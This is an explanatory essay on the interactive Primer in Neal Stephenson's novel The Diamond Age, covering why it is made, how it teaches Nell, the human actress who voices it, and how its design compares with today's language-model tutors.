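# The Young Lady's Illustrated Primer in Neal Stephenson's The Diamond Age

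## Why the Primer is made and how it reaches Nell

*The Diamond Age*, subtitled *A Young Lady's Illustrated Primer*, is a 1995 science fiction novel by the American writer Neal Stephenson. It won the Hugo and Locus awards in 1996. The Primer is an interactive book for bringing up a girl. It talks, draws its own pictures, answers questions and adapts its stories to the child who owns it, while a human actress voices it over the network. A nobleman orders it for his granddaughter, but a stolen copy ends up with Nell, a neglected four-year-old in a slum outside Shanghai. Much of the novel follows her childhood with it.

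Stephenson told Wong (2024), in *Neal Stephenson's AI Predictions*, an interview for *The Atlantic*, that the idea for the Primer came from a mobile for his new baby's crib. Its first cards showed only simple shapes, such as a square, a triangle and a circle, because newborns cannot make out fine detail. After some days or weeks, parents were supposed to snap on new cards suited to what the baby could see by then. Stephenson wondered what would happen if someone extended the principle to "every other form of intellectual growth". He had not set out to imagine an intelligent machine, and he gave little thought to the AI the book would require. He assumed that something inside it would generate the story and make it harder as the child learned.

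The crib mobile accounts for how the Primer keeps pace with a child, but not for its purpose. The man who orders the Primer wants it to change the kind of adult a child will become, and his reasons come from the society he lives in.

### Plenty without equality

In the novel's future, nanotechnology lets engineers build almost anything atom by atom. The machines that do this, matter compilers, draw raw material from a supply network called the Feed, much as a house draws electricity from the grid. Public compilers provide plain food and blankets for free. Nation-states have largely given way to phyles, tribes that share values, ancestry or a faith. New Atlantis is among the richest, and its members, the neo-Victorians, have revived the manners of nineteenth-century Britain. People who belong to no phyle are called thetes, and they are usually poor. Nell, her mother Tequila and her older brother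 Harv are all thetes.

*A Caring Rebellion* (Krista Coté, 2021), a master's thesis on literacy and power in the novel, describes this world as "post-scarcity, but it is not post-class". Class persists even though blankets are free, partly because the neo-Victorians own the supply. *Technology and Morality* (Forlini, 2010) points out that they built the network of compilers and that the atoms flow from their own Source. The neo-Victorians themselves prefer handmade things, which they buy from a clan of craftspeople who could not survive without their business. Handmade things mark their owners' class because anyone can have the machine-made versions.

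The information people get also depends on rank. When the neo-Victorian engineer John Percival Hackworth picks up a blank sheet of paper, it becomes the front page of the *Times*, with news suited to his rank. A gentleman of higher rank would get different news, written differently. At the bottom, Nell's father Bud cannot read at all. So upbringing largely accounts for what still separates people in this world, through what they know, how they speak and whom they meet. A book that could supply an upbringing would be worth more to a thete than anything from a public compiler.

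The neo-Victorians call the Primer a pseudo-intelligence rather than an artificial intelligence. *AI's great brain robbery*, by the historian Niall Ferguson (2025), quotes an exchange in which Hackworth finds the older term rather cheeky. Stephenson explained the joke to Wong, saying that Victorians would be offended by the idea that a computer could replace a human brain and would want a word that marked the technology as a simulation.

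### Finkle-McGraw's problem

Lord Alexander Chung-Sik Finkle-McGraw, one of the Equity Lords who govern New Atlantis, orders the Primer. Stephenson (2025) explains the character's reasoning in *Emerson, AI, and The Force*, a talk he gave to AI researchers in San Francisco on 18 June 2025. Finkle-McGraw had a stable family and a decent basic education but no other privileges, and he rose by talent, ambition and hard work. Like other rich parents, he sent his children to the right schools and introduced them to the right people, but they grew up without the traits that had made him successful. He suspects this is because they never had to overcome anything. His granddaughter Elizabeth's parents will raise her in the same way, and he expects the same result. He cannot take over her upbringing, but he can give her an educational book without her parents objecting.

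The argument's weak point is the step from hardship to character. Finkle-McGraw compares one founder with that founder's children and attributes the difference to hardship. Yet plenty of people in the novel meet hardship early without going on to found anything, and the slums below the neo-Victorian enclave are full of them. Hackworth has the same trouble when he tries to work out how to raise a child bolder than himself. SuperSummary's study guide *The Diamond Age* reproduces a passage in which he has read the biographies of several eminent peers and found few common threads. The remedy is also somewhat circular, since Finkle-McGraw concludes that his money spoiled his children and then spends a great deal more of it on a child.

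His complaint goes beyond his own family. In *The Primer's goal is to produce creative, subversive youth*, Andy Matuschak, a designer of tools for learning, recalls that Finkle-McGraw enters the story reciting lines in which Wordsworth gives thanks for a childhood of free wandering and pities children whom adults watch by the hour and lead about "like a poor man's heifer at its feed". Finkle-McGraw thinks neo-Victorian schools turn out children of the second sort, uniform and dull, and that the phyle must find a way to make their lives "interesting" if it wants them to reach their full potential. He then sends Hackworth home to "ponder the meaning of the word subversive". Later he offers Coleridge's grim poem "The Raven" as an example of what he has in mind.

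In a conversation years later, which Coté quotes, Nell gives the best account of why the ruler of an orderly society would want subversive children. The first neo-Victorians believed in their code because they had "come to it the hard way", having grown up in the disorder that preceded it. Their children believe in it for entirely different reasons; Constable Moore, Nell's guardian, says they have been indoctrinated. Hackworth belongs to the first group, and tells Finkle-McGraw that he chose the nineteenth century as a model after a childhood of capricious discipline and a good deal of reading in history. Converts like him have compared the code with something else, so they can defend or mend it in ways that a child who has only lived under it cannot. On this reading, an "interesting" life is one in which Elizabeth has to find out for herself what she believes.

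In the 2025 talk, Stephenson described the aim differently. He argued that Finkle-McGraw had acquired "a stance" in his youth, rather than a body of knowledge or a set of skills, and had failed to pass it on. He described this stance as self-confidence and resilience, the conviction that one has a fighting chance against whatever obstacles come along. In his account, people acquire it by attempting hard things and sometimes failing, preferably with good mentors and with friends in the same position. He contrasted this with current AI tools, which solve the user's problem and treat failure as a malfunction, but he saw no reason in principle why AI could not help make students self-reliant.

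Stephenson's explanation came thirty years after the event and deserves some suspicion, but it has support in the text. In the 1995 novel, Hackworth already wonders how to give his own daughter "the nobleman's emotional stance", meaning the pluck to take risks and to found a company, or several if the first ones failed. But Stephenson never uses the novel's word "subversive" in the talk, and the Finkle-McGraw of the novel is asking for something riskier than pluck. A resilient heiress might run the family firm with great energy and never ask whether it ought to exist.

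### Ordering a subversive

It is odd for a powerful man to commission a Primer meant to make his granddaughter Elizabeth a rebel, because by rebelling she would be doing what he wanted.

Coté presses this point by drawing on Paulo Freire, the Brazilian educator who wrote *Pedagogy of the Oppressed*. Freire held that people win their freedom through their own reflection and action, and that no one can hand it to them or simply implant a belief in it. Coté calls the Primer a gift of "false generosity" because Finkle-McGraw wants his granddaughter Elizabeth to appreciate her place in a ruling class, not to be freed from its contradictions. This seems right about his motives, since he wants New Atlantis to last and it needs people like its founders. It is a weaker argument that his plan must fail, because Freire was writing about the oppressed and Elizabeth is not oppressed. The book can do its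 job by unsettling a rich child's certainties, even if it doesn't liberate her. Freire's warning applies with more force to Nell, for whom nobody intended the book.

Another objection concerns the Primer's methods. Matuschak (2024), in *Exorcising us of the Primer*, finds a "central contradiction" in a device that is supposed to produce independent thinkers but has a hidden agenda. Nell never learns what the book's makers want from her, and she spends her childhood on problems the book has set. Matuschak does not believe that someone who has only solved well-defined problems will suddenly start to pose interesting ones. This objection is harder to answer than the one about motives, since it would hold even if Finkle-McGraw had good motives. Every teacher sets the early problems, so much depends on whether the book ever stops setting them. In *Nell doesn't know or share the Primer's goals*,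 Matuschak accepts that the book is meant to lead Nell to an interesting life of her own, and concludes that it therefore needs a sharp break between her managed childhood and what comes after.

The critic Alper, whom Coté cites, takes Finkle-McGraw's "subversive" to mean able to grapple with subtlety and ambiguity, rather than opposed to New Atlantis, which would make the commission self-defeating. The novel supports this reading. When Constable Moore asks Nell whether she will choose conformity or rebellion, in a passage that the blog Isegoria reproduces, she rejects both as "simple-minded" paths for people who cannot cope with contradiction. A patron can pay for that kind of training without contradicting himself, but if he is honest he has to accept that the girl may judge against him.

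Some readers doubt that Stephenson lets Nell judge for herself. Kathleen McClancy, another critic whom Coté discusses, observes that Nell questions everything she hears and still arrives at the answers of late-twentieth-century neo-conservatives. Coté replies that Nell leaves neo-Victorian society, which a conservative fable would hardly have her do. Both observations are accurate, since Nell can leave the neo-Victorians and keep many of their values, and an ability to live with ambiguity would let her do both.

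### From Hackworth to Nell

Permission to be subversive depends on rank. Hackworth, who designs the Primer, has a daughter, Fiona, who is about Elizabeth's age. He is a gifted engineer who sees people all over Shanghai using the animated chopsticks he invented, but he earns nothing from them beyond his salary. The Primer could lift a child above her parents' station, yet it will go to a family that is already at the top.

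So Hackworth makes a second Primer. He smuggles the design out in the skin of his hand to Dr. X, a Chinese engineer and crime boss, whose compiler runs on a feed with no connection to the neo-Victorian Source. Hackworth tells himself that he is not profiting directly and that every father has a duty to secure a better place for his descendants. SuperSummary points out the hypocrisy of letting Finkle-McGraw encourage subversion in his heirs because he is rich, while treating the same ambition in an employee as a crime against intellectual property. The project's first subversive act arguably comes from its engineer, who takes a bold risk for the next generation before any girl has opened the book.

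A gang of boys robs Hackworth of his top hat, his watch and the Primer before he gets home. One of the boys, Harv, gives the book to his sister Nell.

The police catch Harv, and he comes before Judge Fang, a Confucian magistrate of the Coastal Republic, the Chinese state that governs Shanghai. Fang has already sentenced the children's father, Bud, to death for a robbery. But he is lenient with Harv, who stole for his sister's sake, because devotion to family counts heavily in Confucian ethics. He lets Nell keep the Primer because Confucius taught that the extension of knowledge is the root of the other virtues, and that "in teaching there should be no distinction of classes".

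Fang does not require Nell to prove that she is clever or deserving, and he does not treat her poverty as a reason to take the book away. Coté reads the ruling as a case for "radical access", in which Nell is entitled to the book whatever her class, race or gender. The maxim about classes supports that reading, but Fang also argues that society is better off if the girl is educated than if she stays ignorant, which treats her schooling more as a public good than as a right. The ruling also deprives no innocent owner of the book. Fang and his assistants notice that Hackworth, the victim, has never asked for it back, and they guess correctly that he had stolen it himself.

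Still, Fang is the first person in this chain of events to act for a child to whom he has no tie. Finkle-McGraw acts for a granddaughter, Hackworth for a daughter and Harv for a sister. To Fang's court, Nell is a barbarian, a non-Chinese child of the slums. SuperSummary quotes another passage in which he asks himself how he is to cultivate the persons of the barbarians in his charge, and notes that no neo-Victorian in the novel asks such a question. Fang finds this duty hard to confine to one child when Dr. X confronts him with a quarter of a million abandoned girls who need schooling.

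According to Coté, Finkle-McGraw keeps paying to run the stray copy so that he can see how the experiment turns out. It is no longer the experiment he designed, because he wanted a book that would add some difficulty to a childhood with too little of it, and Nell already has all the difficulty she needs. Her mother is seldom home, and one of her mother's boyfriends throws the Primer at her soon after she gets it. She lacks nearly everything that Elizabeth's family could take for granted, starting with someone to read to her.

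## How the Primer adapts to Nell and teaches her

Nell cannot read when Harv gives her the Primer, so the book starts by talking to her. Hackworth designed it to bond with the first girl who opens it. It stores her face and voice, and from then on interprets every person and event in relation to her. When Hackworth delivers the original to Finkle-McGraw, he warns Finkle-McGraw to keep it away from other girls until Elizabeth has opened it. The second copy, which Hackworth meant for Fiona, bonds with Nell.

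The Primer's stories come from a catalogue of folklore, which Hackworth's team reduced to the figures and situations that recur in tales everywhere, or what SuperSummary calls "old human narratives and archetypes". Hackworth's example is the trickster, the clever creature who outwits stronger ones, whom Beatrix Potter made into Peter Rabbit. The Primer creates a version for a single child and revises it as her life changes, whereas an ordinary author has to write one version for all her readers, which works best when they lead similar lives.

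At four, Nell lives in a dangerous home with her brother, Harv, and has a few toys. In the Primer's story, Princess Nell is imprisoned in the Dark Castle with Harv, and her toys Dinosaur, Duck, Peter Rabbit and Purple are her companions. The blog review *Stephenson, Neal. The Diamond Age, or, A Young Lady's Primer* (2016) notes that the fairy tale turns the violence in Nell's life into allegory while teaching her to survive it, with lessons in martial arts, decorum and hacking. A small child probably finds it easier to ask what a princess should do about a villain than to ask about her mother's boyfriend.

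The princess escapes, but Harv remains a prisoner, and to free him she has to collect twelve keys from the Lands Beyond. This quest runs through the rest of Nell's childhood. The Primer also responds to whatever Nell is doing. When she practises somersaults, it plays back a recording of her movements and shows her where her form could improve. When she plants carrots, it reminds her to dig up a sprout every few days, and a certain page becomes a microscope when she holds it over the root. Abeles (2010), reviewing the novel in the journal *On the Horizon*, contrasts this "just-in-time" knowledge with the "just-in-case" knowledge of schools, which teach things long before anyone needs them.

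The Primer teaches reading gradually. At first it reads aloud to Nell, then it helps her sound out unfamiliar words, and after some years it leaves her to read fine print in silence. Education researchers call this kind of help scaffolding. *Primer* (Mollick, Mollick and colleagues, 2026), a Wharton School paper about software for building classroom simulations, reports that the research emphasises that the support depends on how the learner is doing, that it fades, and that responsibility passes gradually to the learner.

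### Lighting a fire

The same thing can happen within a single sitting. In one story, Harv and Nell try to light a pile of wet logs by striking a rock against the butt of a knife. Harv tells Nell to start the fire and leaves her alone. The picture stops moving, and after a few minutes she realises the story has become a ractive, an interactive drama in which the user plays a part.

Nell strikes sparks at the wet logs until she is in tears. Then a stray spark lands in dry grass, and a little smoke rises and dies away. She experiments and learns that yellow grass burns better than green, though the fire never lasts more than a few seconds. Wind blows dry leaves towards her, and she finds that fire spreads from grass to leaves. The stem of a leaf is much like a small twig, so she looks for twigs in a grove of trees. Harv comes back as she is returning with an armful of sticks, and they soon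 have a bonfire.

In his 2024 essay, Matuschak interprets the spark and the gust as hints rather than luck. He thinks Nell's frustration triggers the spark, her repeated failures trigger the gust, and Harv returns because she has found the twigs. Stephenson doesn't say this, and a fixed script could have produced a spark after five minutes and a gust after ten. But Matuschak's reading fits the timing better, and it is consistent with how closely the Primer watches Nell in the rest of the novel.

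Both hints show Nell something burning and leave her to work out why it burns. She gets from leaf stems to twigs without a hint, so the help begins to fade before the scene ends. An adult could have saved her the tears by telling her to use dry grass. She would then have learned how to light that particular fire, but she would have had less reason to look closely at what burns and what doesn't.

The Primer often lets Nell struggle, but it never lets her fail for good. Over the years she comes to trust that she can handle anything it sets her, which Matuschak calls "assurance."

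### Castle Turing

A much harder lesson takes place in Castle Turing, where Princess Nell is again a prisoner and must make sense of messages on a chain. She starts with a unary code, in which one mark stands for A, two for B and so on. This code is easy to crack but tedious to use. The name Nell takes 43 marks, plus something to separate the letters. The castle's chains have two sorts of link, which stand for zeros and ones, as Boris Smus explains in a review on his website. Five links have 32 possible arrangements, enough for the whole alphabet, so the name takes only 20 links in binary.

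Nell moves on from codes to Turing machines, imaginary devices that the British mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936 to define precisely what it means to compute something. A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares, each blank or holding one symbol, and a head that reads one square at a time. The machine is always in one of a finite number of states. For each combination of state and symbol, a table of rules gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the state to enter next, or an instruction to halt.

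A small example, which does not come from the novel, is a machine that adds one to a binary number. It needs only one working state. The head starts at the right-hand digit. If it reads 1, it writes 0 and moves left, and if it reads 0 or a blank, it writes 1 and halts. Starting from 1011, which is binary for eleven, it runs as follows:

| Step | Reads | Writes | Tape afterwards | Then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
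| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1010 | moves left |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1000 | moves left |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1100 | halts |

The result, 1100, is twelve. The carrying happens only because the head keeps moving left as long as it finds 1s, since the rules contain nothing about numbers or carrying. With a longer table and enough tape, a machine of this kind can do any calculation that a digital computer can. Turing also showed that one machine can imitate any other if the other's rules are on its tape. A chain can therefore hold a program as well as a letter.

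Princess Nell's correspondent in the castle is the Duke of Turing, and she must judge from the messages whether the Duke is a person or a machine. She concludes that the Duke is a machine. Alan Turing proposed a similar test in 1950, in which a judge asks questions in writing and sees only the answers. Knowing how a device can produce messages by rule gives Nell some idea of what to look for in a correspondent that may be a machine. She could also ask whether the voice that reads her the story belongs to a person or a machine.

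Smus would cut these chapters because he finds the analogies thin and not especially insightful. He is probably right for readers who already know how computers work, but a chain that can be set link by link is a sensible starting point for a child who has never seen a program.

Nell goes on to learn Boolean logic, the algebra of true and false, by redirecting waterways, and punch-card programming by working an organ. Once she can read on her own, she also avidly studies ordinary books inside the Primer. Matuschak notices that she usually meets a subject first through an activity, like the one with the chains, and then finds a book that treats it more formally and in more depth.

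### The case against the method

Fifteen years before his essay, Matuschak would have said that he dreamed of building the Primer. He still admires much of how it teaches, but by 2024 he had decided that the design was unworkable. He was already uneasy about its hidden agenda and its reliance on set problems, and he thinks that both are particularly harmful to a child's curiosity. In *The Primer's explicit learning quests teach Nell to delegate her curiosity*, he argues that the book decides what is worth investigating, sets the challenge and decides when Nell has finished, so she learns to follow along. She did not choose the subjects of the Lands Beyond, and her own interests are side quests. He expects that a real child brought up this way would have a weak sense of what she wanted to pursue.

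The novel contains more evidence against this than he allows. Nell moves on from carrots to flies' eyes, bread mould and drops of her own blood without being told to, and she spends many days on them. She takes the Primer up hills on cold nights to look at the rings of Saturn. Rita is one of the craftspeople who sell handmade things to the neo-Victorians. When she takes pride in earning her own living, Nell points out that her money depends on the neo-Victorians' hard work. Rita turns red, and Nell wonders why she can suddenly frighten grown-ups.

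*The Young Lady's Illustrated Primer* (Rogalski, 2022) reproduces a scene in which Nell, now a young woman, says she next wants to learn "the art of programming, and how ractives are made". She later finds work in Shanghai, writing the kind of interactive scenarios she grew up with for paying clients.

This doesn't prove that the Primer made Nell independent. Matuschak's *Nell doesn't do any original thinking inside the Primer* uses the argument with Rita to show that her originality appears outside the book, and perhaps she thinks for herself in spite of its quests. Hackworth seems to accept a similar division. After Nell finishes the main quest, he tells her that she will now find the Primer's world boring and that it is her responsibility to "make new worlds for other people to explore and conquer". Matuschak's *The Primer is one big "onboarding" experience* quotes Constable Moore, who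 tells Nell more bluntly that the Primer will make her "highly educated, but it will never make you intelligent", because intelligence comes from life. The novel's own characters don't expect the book to teach Nell everything she needs, which weakens the criticism that it can't.

Matuschak's complaint about isolation is harder to dismiss. He says that people usually learn most while doing something that matters to them, often with others, whereas Nell spends her childhood in a fantasy world collecting keys and waiting for real life to begin. This is least true of her early years, when there are violent men at home and she has an obvious use for martial arts. Nor is she isolated later, when she lives near the craftspeople, has Constable Moore as a guardian and spends years at Miss Matheson's Academy, a neo-Victorian girls' school, with Elizabeth and Fiona. Coté concludes from the novel that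 access to literacy is not enough without active participation and a supportive community, and Nell finds some of both outside the Primer. Matuschak grants that the girls form real friendships at school, but says the book plays no part in them, apart from protecting Nell a few times when she is small.

Matuschak is also sceptical that games can teach everything. Games like *Portal* do teach complex ideas without explicit instruction, but their designers tried many mechanisms, kept the few that were fun and only then worked out how players would learn them. A teacher has to start from the subject, which may not suit a good game. An educational game must also compete with games made only to entertain. Matuschak thinks the Primer holds Nell's attention only because the rest of her life is so deprived. Yet she keeps using it after she has a garden, a school and friends, so deprivation can't be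 the whole explanation. Elizabeth, who has plenty of other amusements, gives up on her Primer, which is better evidence for Matuschak's view than anything in Nell's story. The novel can't settle whether games can teach everything, because Stephenson only had to describe good games.

Matuschak's last objection is to technologists who take the fire scene as a model for all learning. He cites a long dispute in educational psychology over how much children should discover for themselves. People who strain to solve a problem may have too little working memory left to learn from it. People also forget new knowledge quickly unless they retrieve it again, and they often struggle to carry an idea from one concrete case to another without a general explanation. He accepts that the Primer does not rely on pure discovery learning, because its characters instruct Nell through stories and its books explain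 ideas in general terms. But outside martial arts and survival skills, he finds no mention of Nell reviewing what she has learned, and he does not find her mastery of the rest totally plausible. He may be asking a lot of a novelist, since hundreds of pages of revision exercises would make a poor book, but anyone who wants to build a Primer would have to include them.

### Language models as teachers

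According to Matuschak, most technologists interested in learning would name the Primer as their dream. *tablet as primer* (Wiley, 2012) discusses an early attempt to build one by the charity One Laptop per Child, whose tablet software was called Nell. *AI-Powered Learning* (Goel, 2020) gives the Primer as a long-term model for combining the teaching tools of Goel's laboratory at Georgia Tech. *The Textbook of Tomorrow* (Olson, Maiti and Goel, 2025) presents a digital textbook "in the spirit of" the novel, with a built-in chatbot that could answer questions about a reading, simplify a passage or write a quiz. The first trial had only four participants, two with the built-in chatbot and two with the same chatbot in a separate window. One participant never used the chatbot, while two others each asked more than a dozen questions in half an hour.

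That chatbot ran on a large language model, an AI system trained on a great deal of text to converse, explain and answer questions. In Conversations with Tyler's *Neal Stephenson on History, Spycraft, and American-Soviet Parallels* (October 2024), the economist Tyler Cowen asked Stephenson whether such models already amount to the Primer. Stephenson answered that they supply one of the elements it would need. Another was the special relationship between the learner and the book, and he didn't find it compelling to go online and ask a language model for a lesson. He imagined an object that a child could pick up and open to the next page to find what she needed that day. Nell's Primer begins with her own toys, whereas the user of a chatbot has to know what to ask.

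In the same interview he complained that the models were poor at spatial relations and basic logic, and that they confidently gave wrong answers in arithmetic. That was a fair criticism in 2024, but it is now out of date. In May 2026 The Decoder reported, in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, that an OpenAI model had disproved a 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A system that can do this can handle the mathematics a schoolchild needs.

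It may not teach that mathematics well. Mollick and colleagues observe that a leading model can competently describe good teaching practice without reliably following it, and that giving help too readily can remove the struggle that produces lasting learning. In their Wharton software, a teacher therefore explains the lesson and the students' likely misconceptions in an interview, then checks and approves a written plan before AI characters prepare the student, play out a scenario and give feedback. The student is told the role, goal and stakes at the start, which avoids some of the secrecy that Matuschak dislikes in the Primer. But each simulation is a single encounter, whereas the Primer gets to know one child over years. Mollick and colleagues also advise against classroom use without guardrails and further testing.

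By June 2025, Stephenson's worry had also shifted from AI models' mistakes to the way the models keep their users from experiencing failure. He added that people who prompt an AI into producing a solution don't understand how it was reached. He said that AI teaching that left students more dependent on AI would be vocational training in how to serve AIs, not education, and that a successful system would paradoxically make students need it less.

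The fire scene meets that standard, since Nell does the work and can light the next fire without help. But if Matuschak is right that the Primer never lets her fail for good, it offers only part of what Stephenson now recommends. Her failures inside the book are temporary because the program can always give her another chance, such as another gust of leaves. She has to learn about permanent failure outside it, as when she and Harv run away from home with no guarantee that anyone will take them in.

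## What Miranda adds to the machine

Miranda Redpath, an actress who has never met Nell, reads the Primer to her. Miranda is a ractor, someone who performs live over the network in interactive entertainments called ractives. The Primer chooses the story and writes the lines, and Miranda speaks them.

When Hackworth explains this arrangement to Finkle-McGraw, he lists the book's clever software and admits that none of it can match "what a real, live ractor can give us". This limitation is odd in a world that grows islands to order, but it fits the neo-Victorians' modest view of pseudo-intelligence. Hackworth also helped to design centaurs and fauns for a princess's birthday party, and he says the engineers wanted only "an illusion of sentience" from them. The gap between software and ractor is narrower than he makes it sound, since he later gives cheaper copies of the book a machine voice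 he considers serviceable, but a human voice is still better, and Finkle-McGraw can afford one.

Miranda worked as a governess for five years before she became a ractor, and she spent her savings on the equipment. A machine took sixteen hours to set a web of tiny sensors in her skin. The sensors transfer her movements to whatever character she plays, but the Primer mainly needs her voice. Rose, in a McGill University thesis that reads the novel alongside *Frankenstein*, explains that ractives range from unscripted conversation to stories with a nearly fixed plot. In some, a ractor has to improvise a good deal.

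### What Miranda knows about the child

Matuschak says that Miranda reads from a script and "can't even see Nell's responses". Coté describes something closer to a partnership, in which Nell's questions and Miranda's interpretation both shape the story. The two accounts can be reconciled because the machine writes the script in response to Nell. If she asks what a word means, the next thing Miranda has to read is a definition, so Nell's responses reach Miranda indirectly, through new lines.

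Miranda probably can't see much more than that. The novel's media network hides the people at each end from each other, and she later has to search for Nell. If she could look out through the Primer, she would have plenty of clues to where it was. She contributes mostly through her delivery, such as how warmly she says a line or how long she waits before the next.

Even so, Miranda learns a lot from the script, because the Primer bases its stories on Nell's life. When it interrupts a fairy tale to teach a four-year-old how to fight off someone much larger, Miranda concludes that the child is real and very young, and that someone is hurting her. She can't call the police, because she has no name or address to give them, but she can make sure that she is the one reading the next time Nell opens the book.

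Nell hears the same voice for years only because Miranda keeps taking the work. The system doesn't require her to, and Elizabeth's Primer uses many different ractors. Finkle-McGraw pays for Miranda's hours whether or not she cares who is listening.

### From performer to mother

Miranda gives up her hope of becoming a star. Her boss, the theatre director Carl Hollywood, later tells Finkle-McGraw that she sacrificed her career and much of her life, and that she was "not merely Nell's tutor" but had become her mother.

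Eileen McGinnis, a critic whom Coté discusses, compares Miranda's role to those of nineteenth-century mothers, teachers and governesses, and sees in it the "crucial but unacknowledged work of professional women in giving voice to new media". "Unacknowledged" is fair, since the Primer gets the credit for most of what Nell hears. But people tend to admire mothers for giving up the decent hours and career that a professional can expect, and the novel presents Miranda as admirable for the same reason. It doesn't address why a man as rich as Finkle-McGraw should get a mother's work for what a voice actress is paid.

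Miranda eventually goes looking for Nell and disappears among the Drummers, a society whose members carry microscopic devices in their blood that link their minds. SuperSummary notes that Nell's adventures in the Primer wind down after Miranda leaves. This may show how much the book depended on Miranda, but Nell was growing up by then and would have needed it less anyway.

The Drummers are using their joined minds to design the Seed, a technology that would let people make things without the neo-Victorians' Feed. They choose Miranda's body for the last stage of the computation, which will kill her. Carl Hollywood tracks down Miranda and Nell with encryption keys that Hackworth brought back from the Drummers. Nell reaches Miranda in time and protects her by giving her a countermeasure from Nell's own blood.

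Nell's rescue of Miranda stops the completion of the Seed, which could have freed China from its dependence on the Feed. Rose admits that, judged by the novel's own utopian hopes, the ending looks like either a failure or a triumph of imperialism, but still thinks Stephenson could not have let Miranda die in a novel that values the individual so highly. SuperSummary likewise says that Nell puts an individual above the good of society, and calls her choice "profoundly Western and anti-Confucian".

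Judge Fang was lenient with Harv because Harv had stolen for his sister, and a daughter who risks her life for her mother would surely impress him too. Nell's case is unusual because she owes this duty to a woman she knows only as a voice. By saving Miranda, Nell accepts Miranda's view of their relationship, which until then could have been a lonely actress's fantasy.

### Harv, Constable Moore and Miss Matheson

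Nell's brother does a lot of the work of raising her, and her mother does very little. The critic Rafael Miranda Huereca, whom Coté quotes, argues that the novel gives its men struggles for power and leaves upbringing to its women, but that isn't true of Nell's childhood.

Harv often has to explain how the Primer's stories apply to the real world. In one story meant to warn Nell about strangers, Princess Nell goes off with one, and nothing she does afterward can save her from slavery among pirates. Harv explains that real pirates look like normal people, without big hats or swords. When the children run away from home, Nell wants to shelter in a park because Princess Nell spends so much time in enchanted forests, but Harv knows that the owners' security drones will attack them there.

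They go instead to Brad, one of their mother's former boyfriends, who lives among the craftspeople. His community will take Nell, who has learned from the Primer how to speak and behave well enough to fit in. It won't take Harv, so he leaves her there and goes back to the slums. Harv never had a Primer, but this is the most generous thing anyone does for Nell in the early part of the novel.

Constable Moore, a semi-retired soldier, then gives Nell a home. The Nerds of Color's *Race and Gender in The Diamond Age* quotes him telling her that intelligent people "can handle subtlety" and grow suspicious when things seem too straightforward. This is close to what Finkle-McGraw wanted from the Primer, but Nell hears it from Moore in person.

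Miss Matheson, who runs the academy, tells Nell to find her own path. Her school is better than Finkle-McGraw's complaints about neo-Victorian education suggest. Rose describes lessons in which the girls count the species in a square foot of forest, perform a scene from a Greek play, and model a Lakota band's economy before and after the arrival of horses. The Primer could have set any of these tasks, but at school Nell does them with other girls.

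The Primer comes closest to raising Nell alone when it teaches her. Another ractor could have read her the same lessons about codes and carrots, and she would probably have learned them. The Primer's record of protecting her is more mixed. It trains her to fight, comforts her when she is lost and teaches her the manners that get her through Brad's door. But although it sees and hears the violence in her home, it prepares her to face that violence rather than bringing an adult to stop it. Harv is the one who gets her out of the home, and Moore later takes her in.

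Love is the hardest quality to attribute to either Miranda or the Primer. As a young woman, Nell traces her confidence to some essence in the Primer, "something that understood her and even loved her". She is right that someone loved her, and that was Miranda, but much of the understanding she felt was the software working out what she needed to hear next.

### The person in the machine

Near the end of the quest, Princess Nell enters the castle of King Coyote, where an enormous computer called Wizard 0.2 appears to rule the kingdom. The name looks much like "Wizard of Oz". The computer puts on an impressive light show while it seems to think, but King Coyote makes all its decisions himself. Nell has to discover that a man is behind the machine, the reverse of her task in Castle Turing, where she had to work out that the Duke was a machine.

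Like King Coyote, Miranda is a human being behind a machine's display, but she doesn't make its decisions. The Primer is more like a Wizard 0.2 that makes its own decisions and hires someone to announce them. The king has more in common with an engineer like Hackworth, since coyotes are tricksters in many folk tales and the novel describes the trickster as a god of technology. The Primer has at least two people hidden in it, one who gave it its purposes and another who gives it a voice.

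In 2012, a Reddit user who hoped to build a real Primer asked Stephenson what to be sure to get right. Willison (2024) recalls his whole reply in *A tip from Neal Stephenson*: "Kids need to get answers from humans who love them."

This advice presumably rests on the idea that raising a child takes more than giving her correct information at the right time. It also takes someone who cares what becomes of her, and who would still care if she learned slowly or turned out badly. A pseudo-intelligence can produce the sentences such a person would say, but nothing is at stake for it. On this view, a machine can help to raise a child but can't do it alone, however good its lessons are. The critic Alper adds that "not just any human being will do", because Nell needs Miranda's particular intuition.

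Nell's Primer doesn't quite follow Stephenson's advice that the answers should come from people who love the child, because Nell's come from the machine. Miranda doesn't decide what they are, although Coté writes that Miranda supplies them as a teacher or mother would.

Matuschak objects that readers who contrast Miranda with a synthetic voice miss the more important point, which is that an AI "designed for manipulation" scripts the relationship in both cases. If the same hidden program picks every word, he says, differences in voice acting hardly seem to matter.

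A parent who reads a bedtime story is also speaking someone else's words, but the child doesn't usually mind, because she can hear that she has the parent's attention. A scripted sentence can be sincere if the person saying it means it, as people do when they make wedding vows. Matuschak half admits this earlier in the same essay, where he lists among the Primer's strengths that a professional "devotes her life to expressing care for Nell through her voice". Miranda also does things that aren't in the script, such as giving up her career and going to look for Nell.

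This answers the claim that the voice hardly matters, but not the complaint about control. A parent who dislikes a story can shut the book, skip a page or explain that the wolf was wrong. Miranda can refuse the job, but then a stranger will read the same words to Nell. If the Primer taught something harmful, Miranda's affection would make the lesson more persuasive. Scripted care can therefore be real and still be dangerous, because the child trusts the person who loves her, but the program decides what that person says.

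The novel leaves open how much Miranda's love changes Nell. A review on the website Worlds Without End finds Stephenson coy about whether the AI or Miranda influences her more. Rose thinks the choice of ractor seems to explain why Nell does better than Elizabeth and Fiona, but also mentions Nell's hard childhood and the possibility that she was simply clever to begin with.

Cost is also a problem. In the MetaFilter discussion *Kids need to get answers from humans who love them* (2024), one commenter says they would love to have such a person guide all their learning, but can't afford it even on a North American tech income. In the novel, a lord pays for years of Miranda's time, and she loves Nell without being paid to. A school system couldn't rely on that kind of luck. For most children, the humans who love them are their families, who are busy and don't know everything. A machine that answered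 some of the children's questions might leave their families more time for the rest, though it would do less for a child as neglected as Nell.

### When a machine can sound like her

Hackworth gives a technical reason for hiring ractors, that machines don't sound good enough, and Stephenson's advice gives a moral one, that children need people who love them. The novel meets both needs because the human voice happens to belong to someone who comes to love Nell. But the two reasons are separate, and the technical one is much weaker now that machines sound better.

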